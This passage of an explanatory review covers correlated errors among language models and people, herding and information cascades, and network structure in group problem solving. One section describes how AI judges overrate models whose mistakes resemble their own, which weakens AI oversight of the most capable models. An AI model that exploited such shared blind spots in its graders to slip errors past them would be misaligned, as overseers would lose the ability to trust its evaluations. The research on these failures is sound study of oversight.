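| Group B | 1 and 2; 1 and 3; 2 and 3 | 1 of 4 |

In both groups, each model is right half the time and the errors of any two models are uncorrelated. Yet the majority in group A is right three times as often as the majority in group B. All three models fail together on question 1 in group A, but never in group B.

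Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured such joint failures in 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the exact ratio between the two figures is uncertain. But when every model gets a problem wrong, a vote or any other method that picks one of their answers will also get it wrong.

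### Models that judge other models

Developers also use language models as judges to grade other models' work, because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge that has the same wrong answer as the model it is grading will mark that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is different.

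In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. The researchers also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike. If that trend continues, AI judges will be least likely to notice errors in the most capable models, whose errors people also find hardest to spot.

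Adding judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones on such tasks.

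Choosing a judge from a different company may not help much either. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real drop in correlation may matter little. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the probability that both accept it is

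*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors falls from 0.36 to 0.26, the share of false claims that both accept falls from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 10% of false claims, that share falls to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models in these pairs still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Choosing a more accurate judge may therefore catch more false claims than choosing one from a different family.

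### When everyone consults the same system

If ten people ask one AI system for advice before giving their own estimates, the system plays the same role as the market report in the sales example. Advice as good as each person's own evidence would make every person more accurate but make their average much less accurate. Excellent advice can improve the average. If the system is nine times as precise as each person's own evidence, the average has an error variance of 0.091, compared with 0.1 without the system and 0.111 for the system alone. But the group could reach 0.053 if it counted the advice only once.

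Evidence that this happens to real groups is still limited. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which 576 medical novices at a Chinese hospital learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In the first, novices who trained with AI help became more accurate, both with and without AI help afterwards. But they had more errors in common than novices who used the AI only while making diagnoses, which limited what a group could gain by combining its members' judgments. In the second, novices who had AI help on earlier diagnoses had fewer errors in common when they later worked without it. So using the same system does not always make people's errors more alike, and the timing of the help seems to matter.

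Spiro tested whether language models influenced forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards those that language models would have produced. They also moved towards the truth, and after accounting for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it doesn't rule out such an effect. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

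Errors that organisations share can also harm the people they judge. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that used language models to rank real CVs, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Accurate firms would also tend to reject the same unsuitable applicants, so error doesn't explain the whole difference. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rank too low has fewer chances to find a firm that disagrees.

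### Mixed groups of people and models

An AI system can make a group more accurate if it makes different mistakes from the people in it. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models. The physicians had not seen the models' answers. The researchers gave more weight to physicians and models that had been accurate on other cases, and to the diagnoses that each had ranked higher.

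Groups of physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one physician improved the results of every model, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to have made the same mistake than two models that were both wrong.

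The models were from 2023 and 2024, and stronger ones may leave fewer errors for physicians to correct. The cases were written summaries that editors chose partly for their teaching value, so the gain might be smaller in a clinic.

People usually see an AI system's answer before they decide, so their judgment depends on it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with one in which a person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The researchers simulated this procedure with 10 existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. It was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all 10, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

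Part of the gain may come from the extra person, whom the procedure needed in 22% to 49% of cases. But the procedure also avoids people's tendency to reject correct advice. When the AI system was right and a person had initially disagreed, that person accepted its advice only 34% of the time, while a second person working independently chose the correct answer 71% of the time.

When the AI system was wrong, the separate judgments did about 12 percentage points worse. People who received wrong advice that contradicted their own view rejected it 80% of the time, but the second person avoided the AI system's mistake only 47% of the time. That person had not seen the AI system's answer, but people tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI system did.

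## Does seeing other people's answers improve judgment or produce herding?

Judging separately prevents people from copying one another's mistakes, but also means they can't learn from one another. In experiments, seeing other people's answers has sometimes made a group's average more accurate and sometimes left it almost unchanged. It has also led whole groups to follow one or two early mistakes. The effect depends largely on whether people commit to an answer before looking, whether the more accurate people keep their answers, and how much influence any one person has.

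### How a cascade starts

Suppose an urn holds three balls and is equally likely to be a "red urn", with two red balls and one blue, or a "blue urn", with two blue and one red. People take turns to draw a ball, look at it privately, put it back and announce which urn they think it is. Each person hears the earlier guesses but sees only their own ball, which matches the urn two times in three.

Ana draws red, which makes the odds 2 to 1 for the red urn, so she says "red". Ben also draws red. For him the odds are 4 to 1, so he says "red" too. If he had drawn blue, the evidence would have been evenly balanced, and we can assume he would have gone with his own draw and said "blue". The others can therefore work out what both of them drew.

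Chloe draws blue. The odds after the first two guesses were 4 to 1 for red, and her ball halves them to 2 to 1, so she rationally says "red". She would have said the same after drawing a red ball, so the others can't learn anything about her draw from her guess. Dan therefore knows only what Chloe knew, that the first two balls were red, plus the color of his own. He and everyone after him say "red" whatever they draw, which means a hundred people can agree on the evidence of only two balls.

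The economist Abhijit Banerjee described this kind of copying in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In the urn example, the group can stop learning from people's private evidence as early as the third person. This happens later if Ana and Ben disagree, because their guesses cancel out and Chloe relies on her own evidence.

Ana and Ben both draw the right colour with probability 4/9 and both draw the wrong one with probability 1/9. If their draws differ, the next pair starts again, so the cascade that eventually forms is right 80% of the time, or 71% if people with balanced evidence toss a coin instead of trusting their own ball. Either is better than the 67% each person would achieve alone, which is why joining in is rational. But a majority vote of 11 separate guesses would be right 88% of the time, and a vote of 101 more than 99.9% of the time.

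The odds behind a cascade stay at 4 to 1 however many people join it. Someone who had drawn three blue balls would put the odds at 2 to 1 for the blue urn and would rightly guess blue. The cascade would not start if people announced probabilities. Chloe would say 67% for the red urn after drawing a blue ball and 89% after drawing a red one, so Dan could tell which she had drawn.

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory by paying people to guess which of two urns was in use. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses favoured one urn strongly enough to make copying rational. A person who ignores earlier guesses in such a round is more likely to be wrong, but gives everyone who guesses later another piece of evidence.

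### Seeing other people's estimates

People can usually learn more from someone's numerical estimate than from their choice between two urns. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate six quantities, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. They earned money whenever they came within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers.

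For two questions, students learned nothing about the others' answers. For another two, they saw the group's average after each round, and for the remaining two they saw everyone's estimates from all earlier rounds. They also rated their confidence after the first and last answers, but nobody else saw these ratings.

When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's collective error hardly changed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. A range centred on the middle of the 12 answers had to include about one more answer on each side to contain it. Yet students' confidence rose more than when they answered alone.

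It is easy to read this as herding that made people less accurate, but the arithmetic points the other way. For any set of estimates,

average squared error of members = squared error of their average + variance of their estimates

If the variance falls and the error of the average stays the same, the students' answers must have moved closer to the truth on average. In that sense, the students learned from one another. But the group became less useful to an outsider. A government that consulted 12 advisers after they had seen one another's answers would find close agreement and high confidence, and might not realise that the truth lay outside the range of their answers.

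Lorenz and colleagues calculated these errors on a logarithmic scale because a few enormous guesses distorted the ordinary average. For example, Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006. The students' first estimates had an ordinary average of 838, but their geometric mean, which is less affected by very large guesses, was 174. Collective error fell slightly, especially when students saw the group's average. The researchers attribute this to coincidence, because the geometric mean was too low on all six questions and seeing the inflated average raised the students' estimates.

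### Why the average can move towards the truth

If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the group's average, the average stays where it was. It moves only if some people revise more than others. In this invented example, the true value is 100:

| What happens | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 110 | 160 | 180 | 150 |
| All move halfway to the average | 130 | 155 | 165 | 150 |
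| Ana moves only a tenth of the way, the others half | 114 | 155 | 165 | 145 |
| Chloe moves only a tenth of the way, the others half | 130 | 155 | 177 | 154 |
| Ben and Chloe move halfway to Ana | 110 | 135 | 145 | 130 |
| Ana and Ben move halfway to Chloe | 145 | 170 | 180 | 165 |

Let *x* be a person's first estimate and *w* the fraction of the distance to the average that they move. The average then changes by exactly −cov(*w*, *x*), where cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. The average improves when Ana, who is closest to the truth, revises least, even though nobody knows she is the most accurate, and it gets worse when Chloe revises least.

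In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether such improvement happens in practice. They asked people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in food, first alone and then after seeing answers from others in a network of 40. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one person had far more than the rest. A control group revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

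In the evenly connected networks, the group's average became more accurate. People whose first answers were better tended to revise less, so the average moved towards their answers, as it does towards Ana's in the table. In the centralised networks, the average moved towards the central person's belief, as in the table's last two rows. This made the average more accurate when that person's answer lay in the direction of the truth, and less accurate when it did not.

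This result contradicts the Zurich experiment less than the two titles suggest. Students who saw their group's average were, in effect, in an evenly connected network, and their collective error fell slightly. With only 24 sets of answers in each condition, a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 study led by Becker in which social influence increased accuracy and reduced polarisation on political questions, despite people's political biases. The mechanism could have failed on such questions because people may refuse to change their answers out of loyalty rather than because they know more.

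### Averaging the answers of small discussion groups

People in these experiments saw others' answers but could not explain their reasoning to each other. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that let people discuss their answers. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again on their own.

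The researchers had complete data from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. However, a single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of their ten members' first answers.

Four groups could beat the whole crowd, even though one group could not beat its own members, because discussion had two opposite effects. It made members of the same group agree more but different groups disagree more. It also reduced the groups' bias, which is how far their answers missed the truth in the same direction. Averaging over many groups removes the disagreement between them but not the bias they share.

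Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that people's first answers are 10 units too high on average and have a variance of 500, so the average of five people has a variance of 100. After discussion, a group's answer is only 5 units too high on average, but its variance is 225. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance divided by the number of groups:

| Groups of five | Average of first answers | Average of groups' answers |
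|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 138 |
| 4 | 125 | 81 |
| 280 | 100 | 26 |

With these numbers, one group does worse than the average of its members' first answers, but four groups do better than 1,400 separate people, whose average can't get below 100. Merging all the groups into one discussion would lose this benefit, because it would produce only one answer, with nothing to average it with.

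A second chance to think does not explain the gain, because second answers improved the crowd's average by less than 3% on the four questions that people had not discussed. Navajas and colleagues also simulated seven simple ways groups might have combined their first answers, including taking the median or following the most confident member. The groups' real answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the seven methods.

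In a repeat of the experiment with 100 students, the average of four groups' answers was again more accurate than the average of the original crowd of 5,180. The students said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together, and rated this description of their discussions 7.7 out of 10. But people may not know how they reached agreement, and both experiments used general-knowledge questions. In the large experiment, only 280 of as many as 946 groups had complete papers, and those groups may have been unusually well organised.

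People's private answers after the discussion were even more useful than the answers their groups agreed on. The average of five private answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. Choosing people from different groups rather than the same group cut the error by another 26%, because people who have just talked to one another make some of the same errors.

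### Mistakes in a shared record

Separate groups will still share errors if they all rely on the same faulty information. Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) compared mistakes that reach one person with mistakes that reach everyone in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*. They asked 600 people online, in groups of four, to estimate a room's temperature in each of 25 rounds. The temperature stayed the same throughout, at a value between 50 and 250 on a scale with no named unit. Everyone saw a thermometer that was always right, but participants had been warned that it might be wrong.

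From the second round on, people also saw their three partners' previous estimates. Some groups saw the exact numbers. In others, the researchers changed the numbers by up to 5 units. They either altered each number separately for each person who saw it, as when one listener mishears a figure, or altered it once so that everyone saw the same altered number, as when someone types the wrong figure into the minutes.

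The researchers counted a group as agreeing on a wrong value when its estimates were typically within 5 units of their average and that average was at least 5 units from the true value.

| What members saw of their partners' estimates | Rounds spent agreeing on a wrong value |
|---|---|
| Accurate numbers | 16.2% |
| Numbers altered separately for each person | 10.0% |
| Numbers altered once, before display | 21.7% |

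The difference between the two kinds of error is unlikely to be due to chance. But groups with accurate numbers did not differ reliably from groups with errors in the shared display, so the experiment does not prove that such errors are worse than no errors.

In both conditions with errors, people moved about halfway towards the estimates they saw, so they did not trust their partners more when the errors were in the shared display. When the researchers altered the numbers separately for each viewer, a group received 12 unrelated errors per round, because each of four people saw three numbers. When they altered each number once before displaying it, there were only four errors, and each reached three people. The average of four unrelated errors has three times the variance of the average of 12. Any two members also saw two of the same altered numbers, and the third number each saw was the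 other's estimate, so the errors they received had a correlation of about two thirds. Members therefore tended to move in the same direction, and their agreement made the mistake look well supported.

People guessed 14 to 18 units too low on average before they saw anyone else's answer, probably because the higher readings seemed implausible for a room. The altered numbers therefore did not cause most of the error. About half of the groups in every condition agreed on a wrong value at least once. Groups with errors in the shared display stayed in wrong agreement longer than groups with separate errors. Groups with separate errors were also more likely to abandon a wrong agreement than groups that saw accurate numbers, perhaps because people who see slightly different numbers have a reason to keep revising.

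Salahshour and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, both now several generations old. Like people, the models lost confidence when the numbers contained errors, but they made much smaller mistakes than people did. They also did not consistently do worse when the errors were in the shared display.

### What decides whether influence helps

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) describes a mathematical model that reproduces the Zurich results. The paper concludes that social influence can help or harm, depending on how accurate and how varied the group's initial estimates are.

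*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, a reanalysis of four datasets with 2,885 participants, found that the effect of having one central person also depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. In the Swiss murder question, for example, the ordinary average was 838, the truth was 198, and half of the students guessed 170 or less. A central person chosen at random would therefore probably have guessed below 838 and pulled the average down towards the truth. If the truth had been 2,000, the same person would have made the average worse.

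Such lopsided estimates are common. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, first answers to most of the 32 questions included many low guesses and a few very high ones. Whether influence seems to help can therefore depend on which average the researcher uses. Lowering the murder estimates would have improved the ordinary average but could have worsened the geometric mean, which was already too low.

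Nobody has to appoint a central person. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that earlier studies disagreed about whether people should exchange numbers or talk freely because they assumed that each method always has the same effect. In the paper's model, the effect depends on how evenly influence is spread. In a free discussion, someone who talks a great deal can have as much influence as the central person in a network. (A network that suits estimation may not suit a group searching for new solutions.)

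When people have equal influence, the gain from seeing each other's answers depends on whether the more accurate people revise theirs less. Bang and Frith distinguish two ways confidence can match accuracy. Calibration means that people who say they are 70% sure are right 70% of the time, while resolution means that people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Estimates can improve even if calibration is poor, because if everyone is equally overconfident, those who know more will still revise less.

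*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes giving more weight to people who resist changing their answers. That would backfire with someone like Chloe, whose stubbornness doesn't come from knowledge. Confidence is also a better guide to accuracy before people see one another's answers than afterwards, since the Zurich students became more confident simply because they had come to agree.

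Answering first also preserves people's independent judgments. The students in Zurich, the people in Becker's networks and the audience in Buenos Aires all wrote down an estimate before seeing anyone else's, but the people drawing from the urn did not. If each of them had written down a guess before hearing the others, the group could still have held a fair vote on those guesses after everyone had said "red", with Chloe's blue ball counting as much as Ana's red one.

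## How closely connected should a group be when it is searching for solutions?

When a well-connected group searches for a solution, such as a better drug or a shorter delivery route, a good solution spreads quickly, but members may then stop looking for a better one. Less contact helps mainly when a problem has several tempting solutions, members copy whoever is doing best, and the group has time to keep looking. On easier problems, less contact mostly slows the group down.

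### How a connected group gets stuck

Researchers often picture this kind of search as climbing in a landscape. Each place is a possible solution, and its height represents how well the solution works. People can see only the places next to theirs, so they walk uphill until every neighbouring place is lower. This always takes them to the top if the landscape has one peak, but if it has several, they may stop on a low one.

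Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are adjusting a machine with twelve settings, which have these (invented) payoffs:

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 45 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 55 | 80 | 100 |

Setting 12 is the best, but setting 4 is also a peak, because the settings on either side of it are worse. Ana starts at setting 3, Ben at 6 and Chloe at 9. In each round, everyone looks at the people they are connected to. Anyone who sees a higher payoff than their own copies the setting with the highest payoff. Everyone else tries the neighbouring settings and moves if one is better.

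In the first version, all three can see one another. In the second, they form a line with Ben in the middle, so Ana and Chloe can't see each other.

| After round | All connected: Ana, Ben, Chloe | In a line: Ana, Ben, Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40, 25, 35 | 40, 25, 35 |
| 1 | 60, 40, 40 | 60, 40, 55 |
| 2 | 60, 60, 60 | 60, 60, 80 |
| 3 | 60, 60, 60 | 60, 80, 100 |
| 4 | 60, 60, 60 | 80, 100, 100 |
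| 5 | 60, 60, 60 | 100, 100, 100 |

When all three are connected, Chloe gives up setting 9 in the first round because Ana is doing slightly better, and nobody tries that side of the range again. When they are connected in a line, Chloe sees only Ben, who is doing worse than her, so she keeps climbing. By the time Ben copies her, she has found a setting better than Ana's peak.

The connected group can also do better. If Chloe had started at setting 10, the others would have copied her at once, and the group would have reached 100 in three rounds, one fewer than the line.

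### Why simulations and experiments disagreed

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups whose members copied the best performer they could see. They compared networks in which each member saw everyone else with networks in which each member saw only its nearest neighbours. The sparser networks found better solutions in the long run.

Five years later, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite in an experiment with people. Participants searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding spot, in eight kinds of network. Each person could see three others, so the networks differed only in how many steps a discovery needed to reach everyone. Groups did better when discoveries spread faster, even though the map had several peaks and should have favoured the slower networks.

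One possible explanation is that the two kinds of group copied differently. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated 100 agents looking for the best string of 15 digits. In the difficult version, each digit's contribution to the payoff depended on several other digits, so improving one could reduce what others contributed. At each step, an agent looked at the solutions of three of its contacts. Agents in some groups considered the solution with the highest payoff of the three, and agents in other groups considered the most common one. They adopted that solution only if it beat their own, and otherwise tried changing one of their own digits.

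Groups that followed the best performer did better in sparse networks, as Lazer and Friedman's groups had, while groups that followed the majority did better in well-connected ones. Groups that followed the majority also found better solutions than those that followed the best performer, whatever the network. The most common solution is often no better than an agent's own, so agents that consider only that solution spend more time exploring. They can then benefit from a network that spreads good solutions fast.

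Mason and Watts's participants seem to have followed the majority, since they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their contacts had chosen. But Barkoczi and Galesic inferred this from the published results and don't know what rules the participants used.

People can also do better in slow networks. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which participants tried to improve a statistical model and adopted other people's solutions only if they were better. The groups with slower networks won every time, on both their best solution and their average.

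The tasks may also explain some of the conflict. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, point out that Mason and Watts's participants could jump to any spot on the map, so one lucky guess could take a whole group off a low peak. A lucky guess is much less useful when each discovery depends on earlier ones.

Another difference is whether people copy their contacts or ask them for advice. In *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson simulated groups of 16 agents whose different skills determined which distant solutions each could see. An agent could either copy its most successful contact or keep its own solution and use its contacts' skills to find possible next steps, as when a cardiologist asks an oncologist to look at the same patient.

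In a model by Akçakır and colleagues, when the 16 agents only copied one another, the group's best solution was worse than if they had all worked alone, and agents connected in a line did better than a fully connected network. When agents only asked for advice, they did better than agents working alone, and the fully connected network did best. However, many members of groups that never copied ended up with poor solutions. A well-connected group could avoid both problems by asking for advice first and copying later. The model probably explains little about Mason and Watts's experiment, in which people saw one another's choices and scores but could not ask for advice.

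### Scientists choosing between two treatments

A group can also stop exploring even when its members don't copy each other. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes scientists who share honest evidence and reason correctly from it, yet abandon the better of two treatments because they share so much of it.

In his example, four researchers know how well an old treatment works but not whether a new one is better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but by chance both researchers get discouraging results, each of which would be 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment were worse.

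If everyone sees both results, everyone's odds on the new treatment fall by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. The most optimistic researcher's probability drops from 66% to 46%, and the others' are lower. Nobody uses the new treatment again, and nobody discovers the mistake, because work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one. If the optimist had seen only her own result, she would have put the probability at 56% and tested the treatment again. In this example, two such unlucky results occur together 16% of the time.

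Zollman then simulated small groups over many rounds. Groups arranged in a circle, where each scientist saw only two others' results, settled on the better treatment more often than groups where everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. He also tested every possible network of six scientists. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two.

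These results apply when the new treatment is better. If the old one is better, every network eventually settles on it, and sparse networks only take longer to do so.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that the circle's advantage depends on the treatments being almost equally good. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. In each round, every scientist tried one of the treatments 1,000 times. With a true success rate of 50.1%, a batch of 1,000 trials has fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time, so discouraging results are nearly as common as encouraging ones. With a success rate of 53%, a batch has fewer than 500 successes only about 3% of the time.

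With six scientists, the circle's advantage was only about two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 53%. It also shrank when each scientist collected more data per round or when the group was large. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, scientists in the circle always found the better treatment, and those in the fully connected network found it 99.1% of the time. But the circle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected network.

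Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that reducing contact is poor advice for real scientists, who can't know beforehand how close two treatments are in effectiveness because that is what they are trying to find out. Scientists also have better remedies, such as collecting more data or continuing to test the treatment that looks worse. The circle helps only because it keeps someone working on the new treatment, and a group can arrange that directly without hiding any results. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, the fully connected network did better than the circle when agents often tried the option they thought worse.

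The best level of connection can also depend on whether agents are biased. *How the structure of scientific communities could affect the public uptake* (2025) models how scientific findings reach the public. A highly connected scientific community made the public less likely to favour the correct theory when agents were unbiased. With biased agents, the public favoured the correct theory more often when scientists were moderately connected.

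### Combining separate discoveries

Working apart can also give a group more discoveries to combine. Derex and Boyd asked groups of six students to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. Two of the 56 possible mixtures of the original ingredients produced a new ingredient, and each began a separate line of discoveries, A or B. After the third discovery on either line, students could get further only by combining it with the third discovery on the other.

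In 12 groups, everyone saw the other five members' mixtures and scores after each of 72 trials. In another 12 groups, students worked in pairs for the first 36 trials, and then each student spent three trials visiting another pair.

| Groups that made | Fully connected | Pairs with visits |
|---|---|---|
| The third discovery on line A | 50% | 92% |
| The third discovery on line B | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

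All seven groups that made both discoveries went on to combine them.

The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they produced their best mixture after only 35 trials. Once someone had made progress on one line, switching to the other meant accepting lower scores for a while, and people preferred to copy whoever was doing well. Separating people into pairs did not always keep both lines going. In three of the five groups of pairs that failed, all the pairs had started on the same line. In the other two, they had started on different lines, but the visits led everyone to work on the same one.

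Derex and Boyd designed the task so that nobody could finish it with only one line, so we can't infer from the results how often real problems are like this. Students could also learn a discovery instantly by looking at the recipe. But a skill that takes years to learn may die out in a small isolated group, so they expect an intermediate amount of contact to work best outside the laboratory.

### Taking breaks from one another

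A group can also vary how often its members see one another's work. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, gave groups of three a map with 25 cities and asked them to find the shortest round trip through every city. Each person had 17 attempts of up to 50 seconds. Some saw the other two members' latest routes on every attempt after the first, some on every third attempt, and some never.

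| Contact | Found the shortest route | Different routes tried | Average route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | Good |
| Every third attempt | 48.3% | 27.5 | Good |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | Worse |

The groups without contact were nominal groups, which got credit if any of their three members found the shortest route. Groups with occasional contact reliably beat those with constant contact, but their lead over the nominal groups could be due to chance. The average route was clearly better with occasional contact than with none. A company that needs only one good route therefore can't conclude from this experiment that its planners should see one another's work.

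Still, contact after a break helped even the person who already had the best route in the group. A route that is worse overall can contain a better stretch, which that person can copy. When people saw one another's routes all the time, the routes became too similar for anyone to find much worth copying.

People can also get stuck on their own solutions. In a second set of trials, participants could reload their best route so far with one click. They tried fewer new routes, and all three kinds of group found the shortest route about equally often, in 38% to 39% of trials.

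### Diverse problem solvers

A group can keep its members' solutions different by limiting contact or by starting with people who search in different ways. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". Under its conditions, a group chosen at random from a large pool of problem solvers will almost certainly do better than a group of the best individuals.

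In their model, one person improves a solution until they get stuck, then another takes over. The theorem assumes that someone in the pool can improve any solution except the best one. A large enough random group will therefore contain someone who can carry on from wherever the others stop. The best individuals tend to search in the same way, so they get stuck in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that this conclusion is built into the theorem's assumptions. The pool is so large that it contains many copies of every problem solver, so the "group of the best" consists entirely of copies of the single best one and can get no further than that one could alone. The theorem therefore does not show that a varied group would beat a group of able people who differ from one another. But Thompson's criticism doesn't affect the simpler point that people who get stuck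 in the same places gain little from working together.

### When less contact helps

How closely connected a group should be depends mostly on the shape of the problem. In experiments reported in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), people guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Networks of local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less. As *Mandevillian intelligence* explains, if the scores have only one peak, people can use any higher score to move towards it, so everyone should see each higher score as soon as possible.

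How closely connected a group should be also depends on whether members are looking for facts or explanations. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, gave 16-person networks a complex problem. When the networks were tightly clustered, people found more varied information but proposed less varied theories. A group facing a hidden profile therefore has little to gain from members keeping facts to themselves, though they may benefit from interpreting those facts separately.

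Copying successful people is riskier when the best solution stays in one place. If it moves, a group that settles on one spot will soon have a reason to leave. In *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* (2026), people searched a virtual landscape for resources that changed over time. Groups did well when members selectively copied those with high payoffs, though the benefit depended on how fast the landscape changed.

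Finally, the group needs enough time to explore and a way to share what its members find. With an earlier deadline, Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups would have won. If Ana, Ben and Chloe had each adjusted the machine alone, Chloe would still have reached 100, but the other two would have stopped at 60.

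## Do teams of AI agents pool what each of them knows?

Teams of AI agents usually don't pool their knowledge well. When researchers divide the facts needed for a decision among several agents, the team tends to do much worse than one agent with all the facts. Agents often fail to mention what only they know, and they sometimes misuse the facts they receive. Some of the newest models share useful data without being told to, but the controlled evidence for this comes from one kind of task.

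### Hidden profiles for AI agents

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for teams of language-model agents. In one of them, four agents must choose one of three places to take refuge. All four know that hotels in West City are ready with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill.

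Each agent also has one fact of its own. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. No agent knows whether the others have different information.

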